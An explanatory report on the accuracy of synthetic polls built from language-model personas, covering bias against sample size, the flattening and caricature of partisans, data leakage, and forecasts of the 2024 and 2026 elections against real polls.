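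Even these figures depend partly on the researchers' own experience of polling. Their prompt specified that people should answer "don't know" 2–5% of the time on presidential approval and 18–35% of the time on obscure policy questions. That is sensible, because models otherwise give too many of their simulated people an opinion, but the researchers would have to guess the share for a policy that nobody has polled.

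The errors were larger within parties: 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. GPT-5.4 pulled each party towards an even split, so its Democrats were not left-leaning enough and its Republicans not right-leaning enough. This is compatible with Pew's finding that simulations exaggerate group differences, because that finding concerns demographic groups, and GPT-5.4 did not understate the unity of Black voters, young people or college graduates. A user can't apply one standard correction to every group, because the errors run in different directions.

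### Why a larger synthetic sample doesn't help

Morris and colleagues found that increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. The error within parties stayed at about 11 points.

The reason is that a poll's error has two parts. Sampling noise comes from the luck of who happens to be in the sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is an error that pushes the result in the same direction every time, and sample size has no effect on it. The two combine as follows, where n is the number of respondents:

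typical error² = bias² + variance / n

Suppose 48% of the public supports the rush-hour charge, but on average 55% of the model's simulated people do, a bias of 7 points. With 500 simulated people, the sampling noise is about 2.2 points and the typical error is √(7² + 2.2²), or 7.3 points. With 5,000, the noise falls to 0.7 points and the typical error to 7.0, where it stays even with five million.

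The larger sample also narrows the margin of error around the wrong figure, as happened with the thermometer ratings. With 100 simulated people, the usual margin of error is about 10 points, so the poll would put support between 45% and 65%, a range that includes the true figure. With 5,000, the range is roughly 53.6% to 56.4%, so the minister sees a clear majority for a policy that most people don't support.

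Adding people to a survey gives the researcher new opinions, while adding simulated people means querying the same model again, which repeats its mistaken assumptions. Human polls have biases too, for instance when some kinds of people refuse to answer, and a larger sample doesn't fix those either.

For the same reason, repeating a simulation and getting the same result is weak evidence that the result is right. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research group's blog, describes a test by Jahn, Klinke and colleagues. They ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human samples and with 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing the human ones.

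### How far newer models help

Verasight's error on Trump's approval fell from about 4 points in 2025 to about 2 in 2026. But the firm changed the model, the personas and the prompt together, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the newer model, and several of the firm's other comparisons suggest that the newer model contributed little.

Morris reported that the average error in the 2025 test ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model. The newest models were not the most accurate. In 2026, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini were about equally accurate overall, each doing better on some questions. Combining a GPT model with a Claude model left the error essentially unchanged. The two companies' models probably share much of their bias, because some of their mistakes would have cancelled out if they were unrelated.

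Changes to the method mattered more. Telling the model to reason step by step about the persona cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Moving the total towards the model's direct estimate of national opinion also helped, especially on recent events, but the result then depends more on the model's general knowledge and less on the simulated people. Giving every simulated person a briefing on current news made most answers worse, because the simulated people treated the briefing as an instruction and converged on the national average it contained.

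Better personas would probably remove some of the remaining error. Morris and colleagues calculated that their estimates of people's attitudes were off by about 3.6 points on average, and they attributed the other 3 points or so of error to the language model. That split is rough, because errors from two sources don't simply add up. A true twin, with the person's real party and past vote, would avoid the error from estimating attitudes, but the Columbia results suggest that it would keep much of the error from the language model.

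On this evidence, better models alone have done little to improve synthetic polls, and better personas and prompts have helped mainly on questions that pollsters already ask every week. The evidence covers models up to GPT-5.4. Stronger models released since then may reason better about how an unfamiliar policy would affect a particular household. They could also make hyper-rationality worse, since it is harder for a more capable model to imitate someone who has barely thought about the question. Morris and colleagues suggest training a model further on real survey answers, but add that for new events this would require running the original surveys, which synthetic polls are meant to replace.

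### Who produces the evidence

Verasight sells surveys of real people, and one of the three people who wrote its 2026 report is a polling client of the firm. The benchmark was Verasight's own panel, so the firm treated its own product as the truth. Pew Research Center doesn't sell synthetic polls either, and it has long been committed to polling real people. It accepts that AI may imitate people more accurately in time, but regards asking real people for their views as a core principle of polling.

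Companies are investing in synthetic survey research. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) lists some of them, including Aaru, which offers synthetic political research, and Simile, which raised $100 million in February 2026 to build systems that predict human behaviour. Qualtrics, a large survey-software company, now lets clients combine human and synthetic panels.

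These firms report better figures than independent researchers do. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* reports that the firm's twins differ from published Pew, Gallup and Nielsen results by an average of 3.3 points, and that ordinary online panels have an error of 5 to 6 points. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* advertises "probability-panel accuracy", meaning the accuracy of panels recruited by random selection, but gives those panels an error of 1 to 3 points, lower than the twins' 3.3.

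StatSocial's figure may be accurate and still consistent with Verasight's, because the average error depends greatly on which questions the tester picks. THESEUS's average error was 3.4 points on its five best questions and 10.4 points on its five worst. A firm that tests its twins on subjects with well-known published results will tend to get a figure like the lower one, and those results may even have been in the model's training data. A buyer should therefore ask for the error on questions that nobody had polled before the simulation ran.

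Verasight's evidence deserves somewhat more weight, despite its interest in the outcome. The firm published its prompts, question wording and the error for each question, so others can check its work. It also reported results that favour its competitors, on Trump's approval and the midterm vote. Its findings on subgroups broadly agree with those of Pew and of Shor and colleagues, neither of whom sells surveys. Its later *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covered 14 races, and the results were also unfavourable to the synthetic polls.

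YouGov runs one of the largest human panels and also sells digital twins, so it has a commercial interest in both. Its report *Why YouGov's approach to digital twins is fundamentally different – and better* (2026) attributes its twins' claimed advantage to a continuously updated and verifiable understanding of real people. That would help with events that happened after the model's training, which caused some of Verasight's largest errors. It would not by itself fix the weak link the Columbia team found between a person's earlier answers and their answers to new questions, so YouGov's claim needs the same kind of test on new questions.

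In YouGov's product, Parallax, digital twins answer first, and the company offers to have live panellists validate the answers within 30 minutes. A ministry could use this to check current opinion of a rush-hour charge, and the live answers would expose a bias that adding more twins could not reveal. But the panellists can't validate a prediction of how they will feel after paying the charge for a year.

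## Flattening, caricature and overly consistent partisans

Pew's digital twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, while the simulated Democrats and Republicans in Verasight's last round were too similar to each other. A simulation that exaggerates the gap between the parties may lead a ministry to drop a compromise that real voters would accept, while one that shrinks the gap may lead it to expect broad agreement where there is strong opposition. Working out which error to expect requires separating three distortions, because a simulation can have one of them without the others.

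### Three distortions and how to measure them

Suppose a survey asks people to rate the rush-hour charge from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

Flattening makes the simulated members of a group too alike. Real Republicans might average 3, with plenty of 1s and a fair number of 6s. If every simulated Republican answers 2, 3 or 4, the average may be right, but the simulation leaves out the Republicans who like the charge. Researchers divide the standard deviation of the simulated answers within a group by that of the real answers. A ratio below 1 indicates flattening.

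Caricature exaggerates a group's distinctive traits. If real Democrats average 4 and real Republicans 3, a simulation that puts them at 5 and 2 has tripled the gap. The simplest measure of it is the simulated gap divided by the real one.

Belief constraint is how well a person's view on one issue predicts their views on others. If simulated voters have too much of it, their ratings of the charge also closely predict their views on health care for veterans. Researchers measure constraint by the average correlation between answers on unrelated issues, and again compare the result with real people's.

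Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured all three problems in the same simulated populations. They gave three 2026 models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys. The table shows the results for one survey, in which 622 online workers answered 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Each figure is the simulated value divided by the human one.

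| Distortion | What the figure compares | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | Spread of answers within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Caricature | Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Excess belief constraint | Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

Two separate samples of real people differed from each other by less than 10% on every measure. Qwen barely flattened the parties but nearly doubled the gap between them, so it is useful to measure the distortions separately. GPT-6.1 Sol, the only closed model from a leading company among the three, did worst on all three measures. It answered all 14 questions in a single reply, whereas the other two models answered them separately, and this may have made its answers more consistent. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that stronger models are worse at this, but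 it provides no evidence that they are better.

A popular shortcut is to report how much of the variation in answers party explains, and it mixes two of the distortions together. With two parties of equal size, whose averages are g points apart and whose members have a standard deviation of s, the formula is:

share explained by party = (g²/4) / (g²/4 + s²)

If the gap g is 1 point and the spread s is 1.5, party explains 10% of the variation. Doubling the gap or halving the spread raises that to 31%, and doing both raises it to 64%. In the seven combinations of model and survey that Bang and colleagues tested, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variation as it did among real people, but those ratios alone don't show whether the cause was caricature or flattening.

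The same arithmetic affects belief constraint. If party is the only thing that connects two issues, and the formula gives the same share for both, the correlation between them equals that share. A simulation that exaggerates the gap between parties or understates the variation within them will therefore also make voters' views on different issues too strongly correlated. Bang and colleagues tested whether these two errors explained all of the excess correlation by adjusting the simulated answers until each party matched the real one on every question. The simulated partisans were still too consistent, with unrelated issues 1.2 times as correlated as in the human sample for Qwen and 2.0 times for Gemma.

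### Flat groups and exaggerated ones

Early work on flattening and caricature mostly studied the text models write rather than their multiple-choice answers. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested four models from 2023, including GPT-4, on 16 demographic identities, with 3,200 human participants. They gave two reasons to expect models to misportray and flatten groups. People seldom state their identity when they write online, so when a prompt names a group, the model may produce what outsiders write about that group instead of what its members write. Training also rewards a model for predicting the likeliest text, so its answers tend to be similar to one another.

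Human studies found that the models' answers often resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than the group's own answers, and that they were less varied. The resemblance to outsiders' imitations is a particular risk with partisans, because so much political writing consists of one side describing the other.

Caricature is harder to measure in text, because a conservative and a liberal may reasonably write differently. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) sets two conditions for caricature. The text must stay faithful to what distinguishes the group (individuation) and exaggerate those features beyond a sensible response to the topic. Text so distorted that nobody would recognise the group is therefore an error but not a caricature.

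The method compares what a model writes about a topic under a persona with what it writes about the same topic as an unspecified person. If a classifier can't tell the two texts apart, the persona has had no effect to exaggerate. If it can, the method places the persona's text on a scale that runs from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona. For example, if a simulated liberal answered a question about bridge repairs mostly with remarks about social justice, the answer would fall near the persona end.

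GPT-4 was most prone to caricature when it simulated political and marginalised groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. The second finding is a problem for policy work because many proposals that governments want to test are uncontroversial and parties have said little about them. The model then has few facts about the dispute to draw on but many associations with the party label.

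These models are several generations old, but the survey figures for 2026 models show the same errors. Flattening also occurs outside politics. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models on workplace questionnaires, found that the typical model's answers had about half the spread of human answers.

The most extreme estimate of flattening comes from outside the United States. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used data from 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals. Three families of open models (Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3) then chose between the same pairs under personas of those people. The researchers mapped each set of choices in two dimensions, placing people with similar preferences close together. In the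 main comparisons, the variance of the simulated people's positions was between 0.4% and 10.5% of the human variance, which means their standard deviation was between 6% and 32% of the human one.

The true figures are probably less extreme. To compare the maps, the researchers rescaled the simulated one to bring its proposals as close as possible to the same proposals on the human map. The two sets of proposals matched badly, and in that case a best-fit rescaling usually shrinks the whole map, including the distances between people. The direction of the result is more secure, because the simulated spread was smaller than the human one in all 270 refits of the map. The models also predicted individual choices poorly. In Chile they picked the same proposal as the real person 51% to 57% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. A rule that always picked the more popular proposal scored 68% on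 a held-out set of the same people's choices.

### One dimension instead of several

*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) reports the widest test of belief constraint. Barrie and Cerina gave 28 models demographic personas and compared their answers to 52 attitude questions with those in the 2024 General Social Survey. They measured how much of the overall pattern of answers a single dimension captures.

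If we plot each respondent as a point with 52 coordinates, one for each answer, the first principal component is the straight line along which the points are most spread out. In political surveys it often resembles a scale from left to right. Its share of the variance is how much of the difference between people we could reproduce if we knew only where each person stood on that line. The share would be about 2% (1/52) if the 52 answers were unrelated, and 100% if a person's position on the line determined every answer. When every pair of questions has the same correlation r, the share is (1 + 51r) / 52, so a correlation of 0.1 gives 12% and 0.3 gives 31%.

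Their second measure uses the determinant of the table of correlations, which is 1 when no answer helps to predict another and 0 when one answer can be predicted perfectly from the others. For two questions with correlation r, it equals 1 − r². They also recalculated the human figures on many resampled versions of the survey, so that chance variation among the real respondents wouldn't be mistaken for a difference.

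Across the models, simulated people had substantially higher constraint than real ones. Other 2026 tests give an idea of how much higher. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that, on a non-political questionnaire, the first component explained a median of 49% of the variance in models' answers, compared with 28% among 263 people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) used a related measure, the number of independent directions in which answers effectively vary. On 15 questions from the European Social Survey, that number was nearly ten for real people and about five for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The personas contained no party or ideology, and the models answered each question in a separate prompt, so neither a party label nor the memory of earlier answers can explain the result.

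Barrie and Cerina then compared people with the same persona traits, which reduced constraint far more among the simulated people than among real ones. Much of the excess consistency therefore arises because the model links different opinions to the same kind of person. They also found that the models overemphasised the leading dimension and lacked the secondary ones. A secondary dimension might, for example, separate voters who want higher taxes and less immigration from those who want neither. Such voters often decide whether a cross-party proposal succeeds, and a simulated public with a single dimension cannot represent them.

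Bang and colleagues connect this to an old argument in political science. Philip Converse held in 1964 that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that consistent ideologies are concentrated among people who follow politics closely. On that view, the simulated public consists almost entirely of the politically engaged. This is unsurprising, since models learn from written text and people who write about politics care about it more than most. It also means that models are worst at imitating voters with weak political attachments, who are the most likely to change their minds about a new policy.

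### Why some simulations widen party differences and others shrink them

Arithmetic may explain why Pew's and Verasight's findings differ. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, a gap of 40 points. A model that gives each persona its party's most likely answer has every Democrat support the policy and every Republican oppose it, which widens the gap to 100 points. A model that pulls both parties toward the middle, to 60% and 40%, shrinks the gap to 20 points. If the parties are the same size, overall support is 50% in all three cases.

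A simulation that gives every member of a party that party's most likely answer can also hide differences between parties. If 70% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans support a policy, the simulation would show everyone in both parties supporting it.

| | Policy A: Democrats / Republicans | Gap | Policy B: Democrats / Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 70% / 30% | 40 | 70% / 55% | 15 |
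| Likeliest answer for every persona | 100% / 0% | 100 | 100% / 100% | 0 |
| Hedged halfway towards 50% | 60% / 40% | 20 | 60% / 52.5% | 7.5 |

Some of the evidence fits this account well. In the round where Morris and colleagues found that simulated partisans were too moderate, GPT-5.4 had given a probability for every possible answer. In the firm's first test, GPT-4o-mini gave one answer per persona, and almost no simulated person was undecided about the zoning question. Pew's twins made some answers look nearly universal, as would happen if the model always gave the likeliest answer.

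Suchecki and Florès report the clearest case of a single set-up that produces both too little and too much variation. In October 2026, GPT-5 mini answered each question once per persona. It made 88.6% of its European personas "quite interested" in politics, and in a sample of 1,000 personas, its answers to that question had 13% of the human variance. On whether obedience is among the most important values for children, the same personas' answers varied 1.47 times as much as real people's. The personas listed personal values, including how much the person cared about following rules, so the model had a strong cue about obedience and apparently a weak one about political interest.

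Always taking the model's likeliest answer can't fully explain the exaggerated gap between the parties. When Bang and colleagues instead drew Qwen's and Gemma's answers at random according to each model's own probabilities, the gap was still 1.4 to 1.8 times too wide, so the probabilities themselves were too partisan. Training also matters. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared base and assistant models and found that they erred in opposite directions, although neither had to choose from a list.

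The Chilean, French and Brazilian results show that the wording of the persona also matters. In the main comparisons there, the models took the likeliest choice, yet the distance between simulated left and right was smaller than the human one. The personas had described each person's politics only as a number on a scale. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia told one model, Qwen3-32B, that the ends of the scale meant "extreme left" and "extreme right", between 20% and 28% of its choices changed and the pattern of disagreement moved closer to the human one. In Chile, with the proposals in their original order, the correlation between real and simulated left–right divisions rose from −0.44 to 0.41. Before the change, the simulated left had tended to favour what the real right favoured. The labels did nothing to restore the missing variety among individuals. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026),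 in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, found that persona wording also heavily influences how polarized a simulated social network becomes.

Pew and Verasight could both be right even if they had compared the same kinds of group, because they used different models, personas and answer formats. In practice, nobody can tell in advance which way a new simulation will err on a new question.

Individual accuracy also penalises more realistic simulations, because a model can raise its score by always giving the majority answer. If 70% of a group supports a policy, the majority answer matches 70% of its members, while a model that reproduces the real mix, with the opponents placed at random, matches only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Suchecki and Florès found the same pattern in their data. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with the typical answer for a persona, while real people's answers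 correlated at only 0.44, because real people depart from what is typical of them. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.28 with those of the actual person.

### Asking for one person's answer or for the whole group's

If part of the problem is that each persona must give a single answer, a researcher can instead ask the model how answers are distributed across the group. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared these approaches using GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. They divided Americans into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group, the model answered every question 20 times as a member of the group, and separately estimated in a single reply what percentage of the group would choose each option.

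Asking the model directly for percentages gave a distribution closer to the human one than collecting 20 individual answers did in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of group and question, and a closer average opinion in 73%. The two methods differed much more in spread. The individual answers were far too uniform, and in many cases all 20 were identical. The stated percentages were slightly too spread out, with an error in spread about a tenth as large. Where a group really was nearly unanimous, the individual answers sometimes came closer.

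Grief-Albert and colleagues show that simulating individuals with assistant models can work poorly. They measure error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the human results. On Pew's economic questions, which had four options each, the largest assistant model they simulated, Olmo 3.1 32B, had an error of 43% when it answered as individuals. Spreading the answers evenly across the options, which uses no information about the public, gave an error of 27%. Olmo's error fell to 19% when it stated the percentages directly. Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model that they tested only on the direct question, had an error of 14%.

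Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, found much the same in 2026 with 996 Americans, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Simulating each person from a demographic persona produced roughly three times as much error in the distribution of answers as asking the model once for the overall result. Adding transcripts of interviews with the same people halved the loss of variety, but the simulation was still no more accurate than the single question. Prolific has a commercial interest in real respondents, but Gong and colleagues, who reached a similar result, do not.

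Prolific's most useful finding is that error fell by 35% to 48% when the model gave a probability for each answer under each persona instead of one forced answer, while still keeping a separate record for each person. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) also found that stated probabilities worked better than single answers with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, and that results hardly improved beyond about 30 personas per group. No method in Prolific's study was as accurate as a second sample of real people. The study's worst method for reproducing the distribution was also among the best at naming the most popular answer, so a vendor could choose which result to advertise for the same product.

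The answer format may also explain why results differ on step-by-step reasoning. It reduced Verasight's error, but Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, found that it made the distribution of simulated shoppers' answers less realistic. Verasight's model gave probabilities, whereas the simulated shoppers each gave one answer. Reasoning may help a model estimate how a group divides but make a single simulated person more certain of the obvious choice. Nobody has yet tested this directly.

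Asking the model for the group's distribution costs a fraction as much and corrects much of the flattening, but it does less to correct caricature. The averages GPT-4o-mini gave were least accurate for conservative groups, and the errors grew towards both ends of the political spectrum. The good results may also be partly due to memorization, since the 2022 survey came out some months before the model's training data ended.

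Asking a model for a group's percentages directly doesn't show how closely people's views on different issues are linked, because it produces no individuals. Correct percentages for a carbon tax and for stricter gun laws still don't show how many voters support both. A researcher could ask for the percentage holding each combination of views, but the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no question, so ten questions have 1,024. A ministry that wants to see how individual voters respond to an argument, or to one another, has to simulate them and accept the resulting distortions.

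Another advantage of the direct question is that its errors are partly predictable. Gong and colleagues trained a statistical model to forecast the error from the wording of the question and the group, and it explained about half of the variation in error on unseen questions. The same approach failed completely for individual answers. A pollster could use such forecasts to decide which questions need real respondents, although all the questions in this test came from one survey.

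### Random variation and real disagreement

Simulated people are too uniform and too consistent, so an obvious remedy is to make them more random. Researchers can raise the model's temperature (a setting that makes unlikely answers more frequent), tell it that real people hold mixed views, or give each persona a life story. Bang and colleagues tried all three, and on Qwen these methods brought the correlations between issues closer to human levels.

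Much of the gain came from noise. A persona asked the same question twice should mostly give the same answer, as people do. In the ten-day follow-up to the survey in the table, real respondents moved to the other side of the scale in 8% of cases, while Qwen's more random personas did so in 15% to 18%. A ministry that ran such a panel before and after announcing a policy would see opinions shift even if the announcement had no effect. When the researchers forced these personas to answer as consistently as people, the excess correlation came back. Suchecki and Florès found that GPT-5 mini's repeated answers for a persona varied only 12% as much as the answers of real people with that persona, so asking the model repeatedly doesn't reproduce the differences between individuals either.

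Real disagreement within a party is stable. One Republican has favoured public transport for 20 years, and another has always distrusted banks. Bang and colleagues built this into their personas by giving each one a level of political engagement, a set of personal values and a few issues on which it departs from the party line, with more such issues for personas who follow politics less. They drew these traits at random rather than from anyone's survey answers, then adjusted the personas' answers to match real results for each party.

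The method worked better than every alternative tested on the two open models when all were compared at the same level of consistency. On the survey in the table, Qwen's error in the correlations between issues was 1.65 with the method, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real people. The method worked less well on GPT-6.1 Sol, which applied each departure too uniformly to every question on the same issue. When party results were available, telling that model that people hold mixed views worked better than the method.

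The harder limit for policy foresight is the adjustment to real party results, which don't exist for a charge that nobody has polled.

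## Forecasts of events outside the training data

A government considering a rush-hour charge would have to consult a simulated public before anyone had paid the charge. Most tests so far have compared models with surveys and elections that were already over, and the models' training data may have included the results. The error on a new question could be larger.

### Data leakage

Data leakage happens when a model's training text contains the answers to the test. A model trained on reports that Donald Trump won Ohio in 2020 can give its simulated Ohioans the right votes without being able to predict how Ohioans vote. Other polls on the same question, or articles about why a group voted as it did, can also help the model even if the text lacks the exact figure. Companies seldom publish their training text, so researchers usually can't check for leakage.

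Researchers avoid the problem with an out-of-sample test, which uses outcomes that could not have been in the model's training data. One way is to use an old model whose training text ends before the event. This gives an immediate result, but only about that model. Another is to record a current model's forecast and wait for the event. Some researchers who study persuasion do something similar by testing models on unpublished experiments.

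Leakage may help a pollster fill in missing answers to a familiar question, because the model can draw on old polls in its training data. But no polls exist about a policy that nobody has proposed, so forecasts about it lose any accuracy that came from memorized polls.

### COVID-19 questions for a model from before the pandemic

OpenAI trained the original GPT-3 on text up to October 2019, just before COVID-19 emerged. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used it to test whether the fight over masks, lockdowns and vaccines was already implicit in how American liberals and conservatives talked about other things.

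Each prompt began by describing a partisan for GPT-3 to simulate, either a strong liberal and lifelong Democrat who had voted for Hillary Clinton and thought the Republicans were a disaster, or the conservative equivalent. The prompt then mentioned a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus and described one of 49 issues as controversial, such as whether masks in public places should be mandatory. It ended with words like "I believe this is a", and GPT-3 completed the sentence. The researchers wrote 179 versions of the questions and collected 500 completions of each version for each side, or 179,000 in all.

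The researchers used another OpenAI model to score whether each completion was closer in meaning to "good idea" or "bad idea", or to a similar pair of phrases, and compared the liberal and conservative scores. A forecast counted as right if the difference matched the direction of the partisan gap in surveys of real Americans. GPT-3 was right in 84% of cases, compared with about half for random guessing. In the researchers' statistical tests, the chance of doing so well by luck was below 1 in 1,000.

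The study did not test the size of the gap between the parties, so a forecast would count as right whether the real difference was 2 points or 40. The researchers also made the simulated partisans extreme to get as strong a signal as possible, so the simulated answers could not have shown what the average Republican or Democrat would think.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because most of the 49 issues depend on which side will be more cautious about the virus. Always answering "liberals" would have matched the surveys on nearly all of them. Travel bans were an exception, since Democrats were less likely to support them. The result is therefore closer to one correct prediction than to dozens of separate ones.

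But that prediction was not obvious in 2019. Psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans had been more worried than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. GPT-3's simulated partisans mostly split the other way, as real partisans did.

The method's errors included some on practical policy questions. Simulated conservatives were more likely than simulated liberals to support requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants, when in reality liberals were more likely to. Simulated liberals were more supportive than simulated conservatives of both closing schools and keeping them open. Which side was more in favour of keeping businesses open depended on whether the prompt ended in "I think" or "I believe that". The researchers had also tested the method on 37 questions about established issues such as abortion and gun control, which GPT-3's training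 data covered at length. For 35 of them (95%), most prompt wordings gave the right direction. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the method works somewhat less well on new issues.

GPT-3 also got fear of COVID-19 wrong, predicting that conservatives would be more afraid than liberals. Its simulated conservatives often explained that the virus was a foreign bioweapon, and one completion put the death rate at 60%. Some simulated liberals weren't afraid because they trusted scientists to deal with it. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that such errors may show where history could have gone differently. That interpretation makes the method hard to prove wrong, because a failed forecast can be treated as a path history could have taken. A policymaker also can't tell in advance which of the model's answers are among the 16% that are wrong.

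The questions also introduced some hindsight, because the researchers wrote them after the event, when they knew which issues had become controversial, and told the model about the controversy. Nobody could have confidently written the same list in January 2020. The earliest surveys showed fairly little difference between the parties, and a sizeable gap had appeared only by March. GPT-3 therefore matched the division that developed after politicians and commentators had taken sides, not the public's first reaction.

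Nobody can repeat the test with a newer model, because newer models' training data covers the pandemic. Kozlowski and colleagues propose training a series of models on text from successive periods, which would let researchers run the same kind of test on many events. For now, the best evidence that a model can use old party divisions to predict divisions on a new issue comes from one event and a model released in 2020.

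### Forecasts of the 2024 election

Forecasting an election is a different task, because the forecaster has to estimate how many people are on each side. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used answers that researchers had collected from models almost daily during the 2024 campaign. Instead of playing personas, the models directly estimated what share of voters would view each candidate favourably. All nine model set-ups that gave usable answers overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability, typically by 10 to 15 points compared with five major polls. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put it above 80%. Errors for Trump were smaller, at 5 to 10 points, and went in both directions. Giving the models web search did not reliably reduce the errors.

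Persona-based samples seemed to do much better at forecasting the 2024 election, but their errors in individual states largely cancelled out. Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *Matching-LLM*, had GPT-4o vote as 6,571 respondents to the 2020 ANES and posted the forecast two days before the election. It gave Trump 319 electoral votes, close to the 312 he won, but picked the wrong winner in eight states. Averaging each state's results from 2016 and 2020 gave Trump only 291 electoral votes but picked the wrong winner in just two states.

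In the same comparison for 2020, the simulation added little to past election results. State vote shares from GPT-4o's personas had a typical error of about 14 points, even though the model's training text may well have included the result, so leakage doesn't guarantee accuracy. The average of the two previous elections had a typical error of 3.6 points. The best mixture of the simulation and that average put 90% of the weight on the average and reduced the error only to 3.3 points.

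Forecasts that rely heavily on past results do well when little changes. Before Germany's election in February 2025, Jiang and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o's simulated votes to fit past results and came within one percentage point of the actual seat shares of the three largest parties. But they predicted 4.5% for the left-wing party Die Linke, which won 10.2% of the seats.

### Fourteen Senate races in 2026

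Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, ran a more careful out-of-sample test on 14 competitive races for the US Senate in 2026. The team started from a post-stratification frame, a table that estimates how many people in the population have each of 21 million combinations of traits. They adjusted it to match the results of the 2024 election and the Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on party identification, then drew 1,000 personas for each state. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model released in 2026, gave probabilities for how each persona would vote. The team froze the forecasts five weeks before the election. They later compared both the forecasts and polling averages from the same date with the returns counted by 5 November, two days after the election.

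| | Synthetic samples | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (RMSE, points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Typical error once the lean is removed (points) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row can be calculated from the first two, because the squared error equals the squared lean plus the squared remainder. For the synthetic samples, the third row is √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0.

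These are errors in the margin between the two candidates, so they are about twice the errors in each candidate's vote share. If a simulation predicts a 50–50 tie and the Democrat wins 54–46, the margin is off by 8 points and each share by 4. The synthetic samples therefore missed each candidate's share by roughly 4 points. In the firm's June test, a similar method missed the national vote for Congress by 1.8 points. Leakage need not explain the difference, because single states are harder to predict than the whole country and the two figures are averages of different kinds.

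Verasight also compared the simulated voters with the CNN Voter Poll, a survey of the real electorate. The simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.79 across demographic groups. The simulation mostly got the direction of the differences between groups right but made them too small. Its errors were largest among young people, independents who don't lean towards a party, and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-5.4 had also made the parties too similar in June, when it too gave probabilities instead of single answers.

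Those three groups have weak ties to a party, so their past is little help in predicting their next vote. This may partly explain the Republican lean. The team had matched the frame to an election that Trump won, and a model that predicts people will mostly vote as they did last time would miss a swing against his party.

### How much fourteen races can show

The test is good evidence that this simulation did not beat the polls, but weaker evidence about how much worse such simulations are in general. The simulation and the polls differed by one race in the number of winners they predicted correctly. With only 14 races, each estimate of typical error is uncertain by about a fifth, so the gap between 6.0 and 5.1 could easily be due to chance.

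About two-thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the lean, and the 14 races are close to a single observation of it. They took place on the same day and in the same national mood, so an error in one tends to appear in the others. The polls leaned the same way. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five pollsters' final surveys in six toss-up races, and every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats. In a year that swung to the Republicans, the same simulation might have looked better than the polls. Testing this would take several elections with swings in different directions.

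Another forecast from the same election made a similar error. Jiang and colleagues used a DeepSeek model and GPT6-luna to simulate the votes of 31,341 respondents to the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, each described by 13 demographic, economic and geographic traits. The forecasts gave Republicans 51 or 52 of the 100 seats, but they won 44. One of the seats wrongly given to Republicans was in Ohio, where the researchers assumed a Republican would win the special election and did not simulate it. In Texas, both models' simulated voters preferred the Democrat, who won, but adding the 2020 Senate result turned the forecast Republican. Past results had been the better guide in 2024, but here they made the forecast worse.

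### Why polls are the right comparison

Judging the simulation only against the final result would be too harsh, because voters can change their minds in five weeks. Polls taken on the same date are a fairer comparison because they face the same difficulty. A government or campaign would otherwise buy polls, so a simulation has to come close to their accuracy to be worth using, even if it is much cheaper.

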